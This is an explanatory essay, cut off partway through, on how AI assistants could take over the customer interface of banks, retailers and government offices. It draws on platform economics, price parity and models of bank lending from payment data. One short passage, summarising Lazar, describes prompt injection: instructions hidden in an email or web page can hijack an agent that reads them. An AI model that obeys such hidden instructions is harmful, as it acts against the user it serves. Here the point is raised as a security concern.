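# AI assistants as intermediaries between people and institutions

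## What it means for an assistant to capture the customer interface

An AI assistant is an AI system that acts for a user, for example by comparing offers, filling in forms, buying or paying. Well-known examples include ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). People have mostly dealt with institutions directly, by opening a bank's app, walking round a shop, reading a newspaper's site or filling in a public office's form. When an assistant does this for them, the institution deals with software that another company, the provider, builds and runs. This may prove to be only a convenience, but it could also give providers much of the information and income that institutions now have, as happened to Chinese banks once their customers began paying through the apps Alipay and WeChat Pay.

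### A saver moves her money

Suppose a woman keeps $15,000 in a savings account that pays 0.5% a year. She tells her assistant to leave $3,000 there for bills and put the rest wherever it earns the most, provided that deposit insurance covers it and she can withdraw it at any time. The figures are invented, but people in banking have been describing customers like her for a while. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes a user who asks an agent (software that takes actions for someone) to hold a checking account at $1,000, move the excess into savings, and top the account up if it falls below $500. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Hedges quotes the banking analyst Tom Brown, who thinks an agent could move a customer's spare cash from one bank to another for a gain of five to ten basis points (0.05 to 0.1 percentage points). On $12,000 that is $6 to $12 a year, too little for most people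 to think it worth filling in a form.

The assistant first reads the saver's balance and past transactions, which lets it work out whether $3,000 covers her bills. It then collects rates from other banks, rules out accounts that are uninsured or lock up the money, and proposes one that pays 4%. She agrees. The assistant fills in the new bank's application, and the bank checks her identity and opens the account. The assistant then orders a $12,000 transfer, which goes through a payment rail (the shared system that moves money between accounts, whichever app sends the instruction). She now earns about $420 more a year. If she has asked it to, the assistant keeps checking rates and repeats the process in the spring.

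Banks remain necessary because they do things the assistant's provider does not. The new bank is licensed to take deposits, and deposit insurance protects her money if the bank fails. Its ledger records that the $12,000 belongs to her. It lends the money to other people and takes the loss if they default.

The assistant now handles the steps the saver used to take on a bank's website or in its branch, which were comparing accounts, choosing one and giving the instruction. If she had done this herself, she might have checked her own bank's rates first or phoned, giving the bank a chance to offer her something better. Now the bank sees only a transfer out. The assistant's provider holds the record of what she wanted, including her request in her own words, the conditions she attached and the offers she turned down.

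In late 2026, assistants that can view a customer's finances are an ordinary product, but most cannot move the money. When Anthropic launched a personal finance feature in November, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Claude could see balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions, but could not transfer funds, manage accounts or invest. *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits*, by the consultancy Curinos, describes software that does the whole job: it finds the best rate, opens the account, moves the money and brings it back when the customer needs it. Curinos expects this to take longer, because models reason probabilistically and it is unsettled which guardrails customers and regulators would want in place first.

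This limit matters less than it might seem. If the assistant picks the account and the saver makes the transfer herself, her old bank has still had no chance to influence her choice.

### Capture, bypass and replacement

The customer interface is the place where a person sees offers, makes choices and gives instructions, such as a branch, a website, an app or a conversation. Interface capture happens when an intermediary takes over this place while the institution still supplies the product. The saver's new bank is in roughly that position. The bank has her deposit, but she came to it through the assistant and may also use the assistant to leave.

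When an assistant captures a bank's customer interface, the bank formally keeps its customers and remains responsible for regulatory compliance and bad loans, but it loses its say in how those customers compare it with competitors. Capture is easy to confuse with bypass and replacement. In a bypass, the customer no longer needs the bank, and the bank shrinks. If the assistant had put the $12,000 into a money market fund, which pools savers' money and invests it in short-term debt, no bank would have owed her the money. In a replacement, the assistant's provider gets a banking licence and takes the deposit onto its own ledger, so the existing bank has a new rival under the same rules.

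The older word in this field is disintermediation, which means that customers or money bypass an intermediary. Bankers first used it for savings leaving banks. Strictly, capture is close to the opposite, since it puts an additional intermediary between the bank and its customers. Hedges uses the word for both bypass and capture, as when the essay describes fifty years of threats to "disintermediate banks from their customers".

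Earlier challengers to the banks pursued different parts of the business, with different results. After American regulators ended fixed brokerage commissions in 1975, the discount brokers Schwab and Fidelity became the place where many people invested, and banks responded by buying brokers of their own. The internet-only banks of the 1990s, such as NetBank and Wingspan, tried to replace the old banks, and none survived as an independent company. The financial start-ups of the 2010s went after lending, investing and data, but banks kept the checking account, the direct deposit of wages and the standing that comes with deposit insurance.

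Hedges, a former chief data officer of Visa writing for bank executives, argues that AI agents are a new kind of threat because they try to take over the customer interface itself, whereas earlier rivals competed for a product, a channel or a margin. The essay's own history doesn't quite support this distinction, since it describes brokers and payment companies that had already taken parts of the interface and the data that went with them. Assistants differ in their breadth, because the same conversation can cover a mortgage, a savings account, groceries and a flight.

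The clearest case of capture so far is the wallet, a payment app such as Alipay or WeChat Pay that usually draws on a bank account. The user links the account or a card once. After that, she pays in the app, which verifies her identity and sends an instruction, and a payment rail moves the money from her bank towards the shop. Some wallets also hold a balance that the user tops up from the bank, so a dozen small payments may reach the bank as one larger transfer. In both arrangements, the bank still receives her wages and keeps the ledger, but she deals with the wallet. PayPal, an early American example, handled more than $280 billion of payments a year by 2015 without a bank charter. Hedges considers the loss of daily contact with customers more damaging to banks than the loss of fees.

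The distinctions carry over to other institutions, though less neatly. A shop whose customers buy through an assistant still stocks and ships the goods, so "capture" is the right word. A newspaper is more exposed, because an assistant's summary of the day's news can replace the articles, and capture then becomes bypass. A tax office or benefits agency is the least exposed of the three. An assistant can fill in the forms, but people can't take their claims to a competing agency, and the law still determines who decides them.

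### Three ways to get a transaction done

An assistant can reach an institution in three ways, and they leave the institution with very different amounts of control.

The crudest way for an assistant to capture the customer interface is to log in as the customer. The user gives the assistant a username and password, and it uses the website page by page, as a person would. This needs no agreement from the institution, and it lets the assistant do anything the customer can do on that site. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents active inside customers' accounts. Bank of America emailed its customers asking them not to share their login details with assistants. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) says that customers who grant such access voluntarily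 could be held responsible for what follows, subject to consumer protection rules.

An institution can instead offer a connection made for software, usually an application programming interface (API), which is a fixed set of requests that one program may send to another. The permissions are explicit. Claude's personal finance feature works this way, through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. The user proves her identity to her bank, Claude never receives the password, and the connection is read-only. Retailers have also built their own connections to assistants. Hedges, drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting from spring 2026, lists Starbucks, Lowe's and Wyndham Hotels among the companies that set up a presence inside ChatGPT rather than wait for customers to come to them.

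An assistant can also make purchases by card, going through a shop's normal checkout and paying with the card number or a token, a substitute number that stands for the real card. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, June 2026) described a plan under which users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent may buy from and decide when it must ask for approval, while Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

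Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a token with its own security code and expiry date, which charges the real card without revealing its number to the agent or the shop. The shop needs no new payment system, but it may have to change its defences. Many sites try to block automated buyers, and their fraud filters can reject an agent that a customer sent. OpenAI has therefore published guidance asking sites to recognise signed requests from legitimate bots.

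ChatGPT Wallet does less than Alipay. As launched, it charges a card the customer already has, and the card's issuer still runs the account and the rewards programme and handles disputes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), OpenAI also says that businesses keep their customer relationships and control of prices, delivery and returns. That is a fair description of the sale, but it leaves out the earlier step in which the customer described what she wanted and the assistant decided which shops to show her.

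An assistant can use a card token to pay a shop, but not to move savings from one bank to another. The remaining options are the customer's bank login, which at least one large bank has told its customers not to share, and a connection to the account, which in Claude's case is read-only and so can't move money.

### The all-purpose intermediary, on paper and in products

Two works from 2024 describe a single assistant standing between a person and everything else online. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Iqbal, Keeling, Ingerman and colleagues (2024) considered the possibility that assistants become the main interface of the future. They reasoned that more information about a user allows more personalised and useful help, so developers have a reason to connect an assistant to as many outside services as they can. Information from one domain also improves the assistant's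 help in another, which favours a single assistant over a dozen separate apps. If the right APIs exist, such an assistant could, for example, book flights, make appointments, order taxis, have groceries delivered and transfer money. They noted that users would need full confidence that the assistant had no conflict of interest.

In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) called the same thing a universal intermediary, meaning software that carries out a person's stated intentions across her other digital tools. Lazar, a philosopher, was more concerned with power. An intermediary governs its users in the sense that it makes some things easy and others hard or impossible, so a universal one could give extraordinary power to whoever shapes its behaviour. The paper suggests that people could avoid this if they were able to run capable agents on their own machines, under their own control, because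 the intermediary would then serve them without a private company in between.

Lazar also thought a security flaw ruled out such intermediaries at the time. Language models do not clearly separate commands from data, so a stranger can hide instructions in an email or a web page and hijack the agent that reads it. A company can require the user to authorise every action, but that removes much of the benefit of automation.

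Companies have since built much of this in pieces. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could turn a photograph of a shopping list into an Instacart grocery order, pick a delivery slot and check out without the user opening Instacart. OpenAI linked ChatGPT to bank accounts through Plaid in May 2026 and released the wallet in November. On Lazar's dilemma, OpenAI has chosen authorisation for now, with a security check for every purchase, but it expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on amount, category or time. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to research products and decide what to buy. The wallet is open only to American adults on the Pro subscription who have an eligible card, so far fewer people can use ChatGPT to pay for products than to get advice on them.

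### The argument in five premises

The case that assistants could do to institutions in general what payment apps did to Chinese banks needs several separate claims to hold:

1. Control of the customer interface brings information and income to whoever has it.
2. Assistants are taking over that interface.
3. Institutions cannot keep assistants out.
4. The gain goes to the provider and not to the user.
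5. The shift weakens human control over institutions.

Someone can accept some of these and reject others, and the outcome depends heavily on which one fails. If the third fails, banks and shops set the terms of assistants' access, for example by letting them read information but not make payments. The saver's $420 illustrates the fourth. If she keeps all of it, and the assistant chose the account only because it was the best for her, her old bank has lost a margin that depended on her not shopping around, and most people would call that competition. If the provider instead ranks banks by the commission they pay it, she may end up with a 3% account and never hear of the one at 4%. She would then earn $300 in extra interest instead of $420, with no easy way to find out.

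The first four premises, even if true, only describe money and influence moving from one set of companies to another. The fifth is part of a broader concern that researchers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. It needs a separate argument, because a bank can answer to an AI company and still answer to people.

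## Why control of the interface gives bargaining power

In economists' models, an intermediary has power over a seller because the seller would lose business by refusing to deal with it. This research goes back more than twenty years and mostly covers card networks, booking sites and online marketplaces. An assistant may have similar power over a bank whose customers arrive through it, even though the bank still has its licence, its ledger and their deposits. How much business the bank would lose by refusing depends on what its customers would do next, and most of the disagreement about assistants is over how customers would respond.

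### Markets with two sides

In a two-sided market, two distinct groups gain from meeting on a common platform, which has to attract both. Rochet and Tirole, in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), use the example of video game consoles. Players want a console with many games, and developers write for consoles with many players. The platform's owner has to decide both how much to charge in total and how to split the charges between the two sides. Console makers have tended to treat players as a loss leader and collect royalties from developers, while makers of operating systems have earned their money from users. An assistant becomes a platform once institutions connect to it, because users want an assistant that can reach many shops and banks, and shops and banks want to reach many users.

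In the simplest version of the model, a single platform charges the buyer *b* and the seller *s* for each transaction. A transaction happens only if both find it worthwhile, so the volume is *B*(*b*) × *S*(*s*), the share of buyers willing to pay *b* times the share of sellers willing to pay *s*. If each transaction costs the platform *c*, its profit is (*b* + *s* − *c*) times that volume. For a given total charge, the platform earns the most when adding a cent to either side's charge would reduce the volume by the same fraction.

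A service that is free to users can be the most profitable kind, because the platform can charge the other side instead. Suppose, for example, that the benefit of using a platform ranges evenly from nothing to 10 cents per transaction among buyers and from nothing to 20 cents among sellers, and that the platform has no costs. It earns the most by charging buyers nothing and sellers 10 cents. All the buyers and half the sellers then take part, which brings in 5 cents per possible transaction. If it charged each side 5 cents, three-quarters of the sellers would take part but only half the buyers, and it would earn 3.75 cents per possible transaction.

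### The competitive bottleneck

Competition between platforms may protect sellers from such charges, depending on how many platforms people use. Someone who uses only one platform is single-homing, and someone who uses several at once is multi-homing.

Suppose three assistants each serve a third of the population, every user has only one assistant, and every bank has connected to all three. A bank that wants to reach a particular user has to go through her assistant, because the other two can't deliver her at any price. Her provider therefore has a monopoly over access to her, even with only a third of the market, and can charge the bank accordingly. The three providers still compete for users. Each new user brings in fees from banks, so providers pass much of that money on to users through low prices or a free service.

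Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Mark Armstrong, who analysed it in 2006, wrote that "platforms have monopoly power over providing access to their singlehoming customers" (quoted in Belleflamme and Peitz, *Platform Competition*, 2018). He added that the high charges would leave fewer sellers on the platforms than is best for society.

A bottleneck can form without anyone imposing it. *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts* (Armstrong and Wright, 2007) shows that this happens when sellers regard the platforms as interchangeable and buyers don't. Sellers then join several platforms while buyers join only one, and sellers get none of the gains from trade. Consumers' habits can reinforce the bottleneck. According to Oxera's *Home advantage* (2020), consumers are likely to use a single price comparison site if they think many insurers are on several of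 them. By the same logic, each bank that connects to every assistant gives users less reason to try a second one.

Monopoly power over access doesn't always mean high charges. Belleflamme and Peitz compared a market in which buyers and sellers each use only one platform with one in which sellers can join both, and found that sellers sometimes pay less when they can join both. In the simplest case, neither side cares how many people are on the other. Let *c* be a platform's cost per seller, *t* the strength of sellers' preferences between platforms, and *r* what a platform is worth to a seller who finds it a perfect fit. The price is *c* + *t* when sellers must choose one platform and (*r* + *c*)/2 when they can join both. With *c* = 0, *t* = 4 and *r* = 7, the price falls from 4 to 3.5. A seller who can join both compares each platform with not joining it, which can make sellers more sensitive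 to price than choosing between two rivals would.

Personal computer operating systems are an example of a bottleneck with low charges. Most people use one operating system and most developers write for several, yet the systems' makers have charged developers little or nothing for access and earned their profits from users. An assistant's provider could do the same by giving institutions free access and selling subscriptions to users.

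Teh, Liu and colleagues, in *Multihoming and oligopolistic platform competition*, found that buyers' loyalty to a platform matters more than how many platforms they have joined. In their model everyone can join every platform at no cost, but buyers may still prefer to transact on a particular one. If that preference is strong, the outcome resembles a bottleneck and sellers pay high fees. If it is weak, a seller can leave an expensive platform and most buyers will follow to a cheaper one, so total fees fall close to cost. To a shop, a user who has three assistants but does all her shopping through one is much like a user who has only one.

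Teh and colleagues also found that total fees always fall when more platforms enter the market, but who benefits depends on buyers' habits. New entrants make platforms compete harder for sellers when most buyers use several platforms, and harder for buyers when most use only one. Having ten assistants instead of three would therefore benefit users, but banks might gain little if each user still relied on one.

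### What an institution would pay

Suppose a bank earns a margin *m* on each customer who comes through an assistant, before paying the assistant's provider. If the bank refuses to deal with the assistant, a share *d* of those customers would come to it directly, and it would lose the rest. The bank would then earn an average of *dm* per customer by refusing and *m* minus the fee by accepting, so it should accept any fee below *m*(1 − *d*).

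With a margin of 10, the results are:

| Share who would come directly (*d*) | What the bank keeps per user if it refuses | The most it will pay per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 |

In the last row, the provider can take nine tenths of the margin without holding a licence or lending any money. The term 1 − *d* is close to what Rochet and Tirole call the singlehoming index, the share of a platform's buyers who stop trading with a seller once the seller leaves that platform. In their model, buyers who keep trading with the seller use a rival platform, whereas here they go directly to the bank.

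The formula gives only the most a bank would pay. The actual fee depends on bargaining, and the provider also loses if there is no deal, because an assistant that can't reach a popular bank is worth less to its users. A provider may also find charging impractical. In 2025, OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT that charged merchants a small fee. *Going Headless* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guidance now recommends an external checkout for most developers and limits payment inside ChatGPT to selected partners.

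The calculation also covers only one bank's refusal in isolation. If only that bank refuses, the assistant can offer the user another bank in the same conversation, and *d* may be as low as 0.1. If every bank refused, a user who wanted a savings account would have to visit a bank herself, and *d* might be 0.8. Banks would therefore pay at most 2 per customer if they decided as a group, but up to 9 if each decided alone. The formal models above mostly leave out this competition between institutions. Belleflamme and Peitz, for instance, assume that each seller's product is entirely different from the others, so no seller loses a customer to a competitor. Such models probably understate the intermediary's power over institutions with similar products.

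*d* also differs between customers. It is zero for users who would never have heard of the bank without the assistant, so even a fee of 9 leaves the bank 1 better off. A small new bank might gladly pay that. For a large bank, the same fee is a loss when it applies to customers the bank already had, particularly if the remaining margin of 1 no longer covers its branches and computer systems. *d* can also change over time. Someone who hasn't opened her bank's app for two years is less likely to go back to it than someone who stopped last month, so an institution that finds the fee acceptable at first may find it harder to refuse later.

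### When the direct price can't be lower

An institution can raise *d* by charging less to people who come directly. A hotel that pays an intermediary 6 for each booking could take 4 off the price for guests who book on its own site. Intermediaries have often prevented this with price parity clauses, which forbid a seller to charge less elsewhere. Edelman and Wright (2015) modelled the consequences in *Price Coherence and Excessive Intermediation* and found that retail prices rise and people use intermediaries too much.

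Suppose it costs a hotel 100 to supply a room, including a normal profit, and hotels compete closely enough for prices to follow costs. An assistant's provider charges the hotel 6 per booking and saves the guest effort that she values at 2. If hotels can set prices freely, they will charge 100 for a direct booking and 106 for a booking through the assistant. The guest won't pay 6 more to save effort she values at 2, so the provider has to cut its fee to 2 or lose the business.

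Now suppose hotels must charge the same price everywhere. A guest pays no more for using the assistant, so she uses it for the convenience. Once half the guests book this way, hotels' average cost is 103, and everyone pays 103. Guests who book directly get nothing for the extra 3, so they have a reason to switch too. Once everyone has switched, the price is 106, and each guest is paying 6 for a convenience worth 2. A guest who goes back to booking directly saves nothing, because the room costs 106 on the hotel's own site too.

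More competition between intermediaries makes the problem worse. Guests don't see the fee that hotels pay, so a new intermediary gains few guests by lowering it. It gains more by raising the fee and using the money to offer guests rebates or points. *Price Coherence*, Edelman's plain-language account of the research, gives the example of online travel agents, which charged airlines about $3 per flight segment, or $12 for a typical American round trip with connections. Few travellers would have paid $12 to avoid retyping their name and card number, but the fare was the same whether they booked through the agent or directly with the airline. Credit cards work similarly, charging the seller about 3%.

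Edelman notes that laws and customs can keep prices equal without a contract clause, and any seller who finds it awkward to quote two prices may charge just one. Courts have allowed some of the contractual restrictions. Teh and colleagues point out that in *Ohio v. American Express*, the US Supreme Court let the card company keep preventing merchants from nudging customers towards cheaper cards.

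Assistants may not follow this pattern. OpenAI says that businesses selling through ChatGPT Wallet keep control of their prices. If so, they can charge less on their own sites. An assistant that searches thoroughly for the lowest price would also find the hotel's direct discount and tell the user about it. But a provider that earns a fee on each booking has a reason not to want its assistant to do this.

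### Scarce assets behind the interface

The main argument on the institutions' side is that the interface is worthless without a product behind it. An assistant can't insure a deposit, fly an aircraft or stock washing machines. The economist David Teece developed the general form of this argument in 1986. Hydari and Muzaffar apply it to companies that sell specialised AI products, for example in accounting or law, and must decide whether to let general-purpose agents take over their interface.

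Teece asked why the inventor of a product often fails to profit from it. The standard example is the CT scanner. The British company EMI made the breakthrough, but firms such as GE and Siemens were better placed to build the business because they had the manufacturing capacity, hospital sales teams and service networks. Teece called these complementary assets. Generic assets, which anyone can rent or buy, give their owner no particular advantage. Specialised assets depend on the innovation, although the innovation could work with substitutes. Owners of cospecialised assets are in the strongest position, because the asset and the innovation depend on each other and neither is easy to replace.

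Owning these assets matters most when the innovation is easy to copy. That favours institutions, at least as far as the technology goes, because several companies offer capable assistants and none has a model the others can't come close to matching. If the assistant is like EMI's scanner, banks and retailers would be in GE's position.

The weakness of this argument is that an asset can be indispensable without being scarce. The saver from the previous section needed an insured account with immediate access, so her assistant had to find her a licensed bank, but many banks would have met that need. To the provider, a banking licence is close to a generic asset. Without one, the provider can't take deposits itself, but it can still send the saver to whichever bank pays the most for her. In the earlier calculation, a licence raises *d* only if competing banks with the same licence aren't available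 through the assistant. The interface is also a complementary asset, like GE's sales teams, and the provider owns it.

Some assets are harder to replace. Hydari and Muzaffar think the most valuable ones involve accountability, such as an accountant's signature on an audit, the evidence that makes a conclusion defensible in court, or the official record against which others check their own. An AI system can draft the audit, but a client who needs a licensed person to answer for it can't use the draft alone. A company with a specialised AI product, which they call a vertical firm, can therefore often give up its interface and still earn money if it keeps control of these assets.

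Technical openness may give companies only limited protection. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, makes it easier for a company to offer its service through several assistants. But an assistant's provider can still build a competing function, change which outside tool the assistant tries first, or study which of the company's results users accept or reject and learn to do without the company. The provider needs no contract with the company to do this, because it owns the interface where users make their requests.

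### Does cheap switching remove the power?

A different objection is that assistants will make switching so easy that no intermediary keeps much power. Two groups of economists have argued versions of this, though both also describe how it could fail.

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI assistants could make it easier to switch providers. Someone who is unhappy with her tax preparer may stay because she would have to explain her whole financial situation to a new one. If she has an assistant that knows her affairs, and each tax preparer has an AI agent that can answer its questions, she can find a better one with almost no effort. Marketplaces such as Amazon and Expedia exist partly because they standardise how buyers and sellers deal with each other. Agents that can negotiate in ordinary language need less standardisation, so they might bypass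 the marketplace. Intermediaries could still be useful for checking quality or settling disputes, but users could leave them easily, which would limit what they could charge.

A group at Microsoft Research distinguishes between what agents can technically do and whom the market allows them to deal with. The group uses the term "agentic walled gardens" for a possible closed market in which a few companies offer free assistants and control which businesses' agents can reach them, much as Apple and Google control access to their app stores. In March 2025, for example, Meta gave businesses free AI agents for their Facebook and Instagram pages, but only people on Meta's own platforms could use them. Closed systems can screen out fraud and insure users against an agent's mistakes, but they can also concentrate power in the companies that run them.

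In the open version, a web of agents, any assistant can deal with any business, just as any browser can open any website. For this to work, many companies and governments would have to agree on common standards and reliable ways to identify trustworthy agents. Even then, the bottleneck might remain, because users would still need a way to find the right businesses among millions. Rothschild and colleagues expect paid ranking wherever a few services dominate that search. The World Wide Web is also open, yet people find much of what is on it through a few search engines.

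Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people stay with a bank or a payroll company mostly because leaving is a chore. Someone has to move old records, change recurring payments, tell everyone concerned and make sure nothing breaks. An agent can do each of these and check the result, perhaps running the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. As automation becomes cheaper, they expect switching costs to fall towards zero. Agents also make it easier for both buyers and sellers to use several platforms at once (multi-homing). A host's agent can list a holiday flat on five rental sites and keep the calendars in step, while a traveller's agent searches all five and ranks the results by her preferences.

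A rental site in that position loses its power to decide what people see, but someone else may still have it. Catalini and colleagues write that whoever controls the final interface "controls the economic value", regardless of what lies underneath. Their argument about easy switching therefore supports a loss of bargaining power for banks and marketplaces more clearly than for the assistant's provider.

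Assistants make it easier for people to multi-home, or use several banks or shops, which reduces the institutions' hold on their customers. An assistant provider's hold on its users weakens only if people also use several assistants, and that may not become easier. Rothschild and colleagues' unhappy taxpayer can change preparers easily because her assistant already has all her information. If she changed assistants, she might have to provide it all again. Catalini and colleagues say that lock-in survives where a company has built up context that customers can't take with them. A few years of conversations about someone's money, health and family would be a good example. An assistant could help users export this history, but its provider has little reason to make that easy.

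Institutions benefit when users have a second assistant, and they benefit more if it charges less. The bank in the earlier example has a margin of 10 and a direct share of 0.1. Suppose that six in ten of the first assistant's users would reach the bank through a second assistant if the first were unavailable, and that the second provider charges 2. If the bank refuses the first provider, it keeps 1 per user from direct customers and 4.8 through the second assistant. The most it would pay the first provider is therefore 4.2, down from 9. If the second provider raises its fee to match the first's, that maximum rises to 7.5.

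Bargaining power could also go to users, if they ran their own agents as Lazar suggested. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an agent, which would keep the user's private information on her device unless she agreed to share it. The agent would still do part of its work in the cloud, and two of the paper's authors work at Huawei, which makes phones. A company that controlled the phone's software could gain the power that the assistant's provider would otherwise have.

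### Who is right, and for which institutions

Savings accounts come close to the conditions that favour assistant providers. Insured accounts with similar terms differ mainly in their rate, so a bank that refuses to work with an assistant is easy to replace. If a saver relies on one assistant and can't take her history elsewhere, the bank can't reach her through a rival provider. More providers would do little to change this as long as each saver stays with one.

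Institutions have less to worry about when customers want something in particular. An airline with the only direct flight between two cities would keep most of its passengers if it withdrew its flights from an assistant, since they would notice the missing flight and look for it. The airline might get the assistant's provider to pay for its schedule. Its bargaining position is weaker on a route with four competing carriers, and weaker still if it has promised never to charge less on its own site.

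Low switching costs will protect everyone, as some economists expect, if people can change assistants as easily as assistants can change banks. For that, people would need either to be able to take their histories with them or to regularly rely on several assistants. They would also need a way to find businesses that isn't controlled by a single company. Fees would then fall towards the cost of running the service, and users would get most of the benefit of comparing offers.

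A tax office is an extreme case. Every taxpayer has to deal with it whether or not her assistant can, so *d* is 1 and the tax office would pay a provider nothing to keep her, though the provider can still charge the taxpayer.

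## Information institutions lose when customers go through an intermediary

If a woman in Shanghai pays for lunch with a bank card, her bank's records show the restaurant's name and location. If she pays from the same account with Alipay or WeChat Pay, the bank sees only a payment to Alipay or WeChat. Conroy described this loss in *Chinese banks struggle in m-payments battle against 3rd party providers*, when the apps were displacing cards. The bank could still see the amount and time of each payment, but could no longer tell whether she had spent the money on medicine, school fees or lottery tickets.

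Banks also lost fees, which the consultancy Kapronasia estimated at about $20 billion in 2015. Analysts thought the missing data would hurt more, because Chinese banks earn most of their money from interest on loans. The banks had long concentrated on large companies and paid little attention to consumers. When profits from corporate business came under pressure, they turned to consumers, but by then the wallets had the spending records.

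### Why lenders want payment records

A late salary, a credit line that is always fully drawn or a shop's falling takings can show up in an account months before a missed repayment. *The Interoperability of Financial Data*, by Akoguz, Roukny and Vadasz, traces this idea to Black's work in 1975 and reviews later studies that support it. In those studies, borrowers' use of credit lines, breaches of account limits and incoming money all helped to predict default. Past transactions help a bank decide whom to lend to, and a continuing feed lets it monitor borrowers after it has lent to them.

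Chinese banks could still see wages arriving but lost the detail of customers' spending. There is some indirect evidence that spending data matters more than income data. VoxChina's *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments* reports that the cashless share of a borrower's outgoings predicted loan decisions and defaults better than the cashless share of its income. The suggested reason is that a business that makes traceable payments has less room to spend company money on its owner. However, the study didn't test what a lender loses when it can no longer see merchants' names.

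### A bank that learns from payments

*When FinTech Competes for Payment Flows* (Parlour, Rajan and Zhu, 2022) models what happens to a bank's prices and loans when another company takes over some of its customers' payments. In the model, one bank processes payments and makes loans. Two identical payment companies only process payments, and competition between them pushes their price down to their cost, which the model sets at zero.

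In the model, some consumers are more likely to repay a loan than others. Each consumer knows whether she is a safe or risky borrower, but the bank doesn't. Consumers also differ in how much they like using the bank for payments, which is termed bank affinity. It is high for someone who values the bank's investment advice and negative for someone who lives hours from a branch.

Events happen in this order:

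1. The bank sets a price for its payment service. This includes account fees and whatever it saves by paying depositors less than the market rate.
2. Each consumer chooses the bank, a payment company or cash.
3. Some consumers need a loan and apply to the bank. If the bank has handled an applicant's payments, it has an imperfect signal of whether she is safe.
4. The bank offers two loans, and the applicant takes one or neither.
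5. She repays or defaults.

The bank can't find out whether an applicant is safe or risky by asking, so it offers a large loan for safe borrowers and a small one for risky borrowers, on terms that lead each type to pick the loan meant for it. The small loan leaves a risky borrower no better off than if she hadn't borrowed. A safe borrower would benefit from the small loan because she is less likely to default and suffer the consequences. The large loan therefore has to benefit her at least as much, or she would take the small one. The bank can reduce this benefit by making the small loan smaller, but it then earns less from risky borrowers. This trade-off is more worthwhile when an applicant is more likely to be safe.

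In symbols, let *s* and *r* be the repayment probabilities of safe and risky borrowers, *A* what a borrower earns on each unit she borrows, *λ* the harm she suffers from defaulting, and *γ* the bank's cost of capital. Let *κ* be the bank's odds that the applicant is safe, so that *κ* = 2 means she is twice as likely to be safe as risky. The risky borrower's loan is then

*q* = (*rA* − 1) / [*γ* + *λ*(1 − *r*) + *λκ*(*s*/*r* − 1)]

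and the safe borrower's gain is (*s*/*r* − 1) × (*λ*/2) × *q*². With values from one of the paper's numerical examples (*s* = 0.99, *r* = 0.8, *A* = 2, *λ* = 0.4, *γ* = 0.2), the formulas give:

| Bank's odds that the applicant is safe (*κ*) | Size of the risky borrower's loan | Safe borrower's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.077 |

Suppose half of all applicants are safe. Without payment data, the bank treats every applicant as in the middle row. If the data gives it a signal that is right two times out of three, it moves to the bottom row after a good signal and to the top row after a bad one. A safe borrower then gains 0.105 on average, down from 0.122, so the bank's better information leaves her worse off. Parlour and colleagues see such results as an economic reason for consumers to want privacy. Payment data can also make safe borrowers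 better off, for instance when nearly all applicants are safe and the bank would leave them very little without it.

Payment data always raises the bank's profit on a loan, but only slightly in this example. Average profit rises from 1.417 to 1.424, or half a percent, and even perfect knowledge would add only about 6%. The gain is small because the pair of loans already largely separates the two types of borrower, and both are worth lending to. The data would probably be worth much more to a bank that had to decide whom to turn away.

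### What a rival payment service changes

When the payment companies arrive, everyone who used cash switches to them, and so do the bank's weakly attached customers. The bank may then raise its price rather than cut it, if the customers who remain are strongly attached to it.

An invented example, which leaves loans aside, shows how. Out of 100 people, 70 would pay up to 5 to use the bank for payments instead of cash, and the other 30 would pay up to 12. The bank earns the most by charging 5 and serving everyone, which brings in 500. Then a free app appears, and everyone values it at 4 more than cash. The larger group will now pay the bank at most 1, and the smaller group at most 8. Serving all 100 people at 1 would bring in 100, while serving only the 30 at 8 brings in 240. The bank therefore raises its price from 5 to 8, earns less than half of what it did, and can no longer see how the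 70 customers who left spend their money.

In the full model the bank's total profit always falls, but the effect on consumers varies:

- Risky borrowers who used cash are better off. They get electronic payments, and they never gained anything from loans that they could now lose.
- Risky borrowers who stay with the bank gain if its price falls and lose if it rises.
- For safe borrowers who stay, the result also depends on who has left. If the app attracts mostly risky borrowers, the bank's remaining customers are mostly safe. The bank takes this into account and offers them worse terms.

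Parlour and colleagues suggest that this is why people tend to call payment apps "inclusive" in poorer countries, where many have no bank account, and "disruptive" in richer ones.

### Selling the records or carrying them

Parlour and colleagues also consider two ways for the bank to recover the records it loses when people pay by app.

In one, the payment companies sell the bank the records. Because these companies compete for users, they pass the proceeds on as rewards for using their apps. The bank then has to offer better prices to keep customers.

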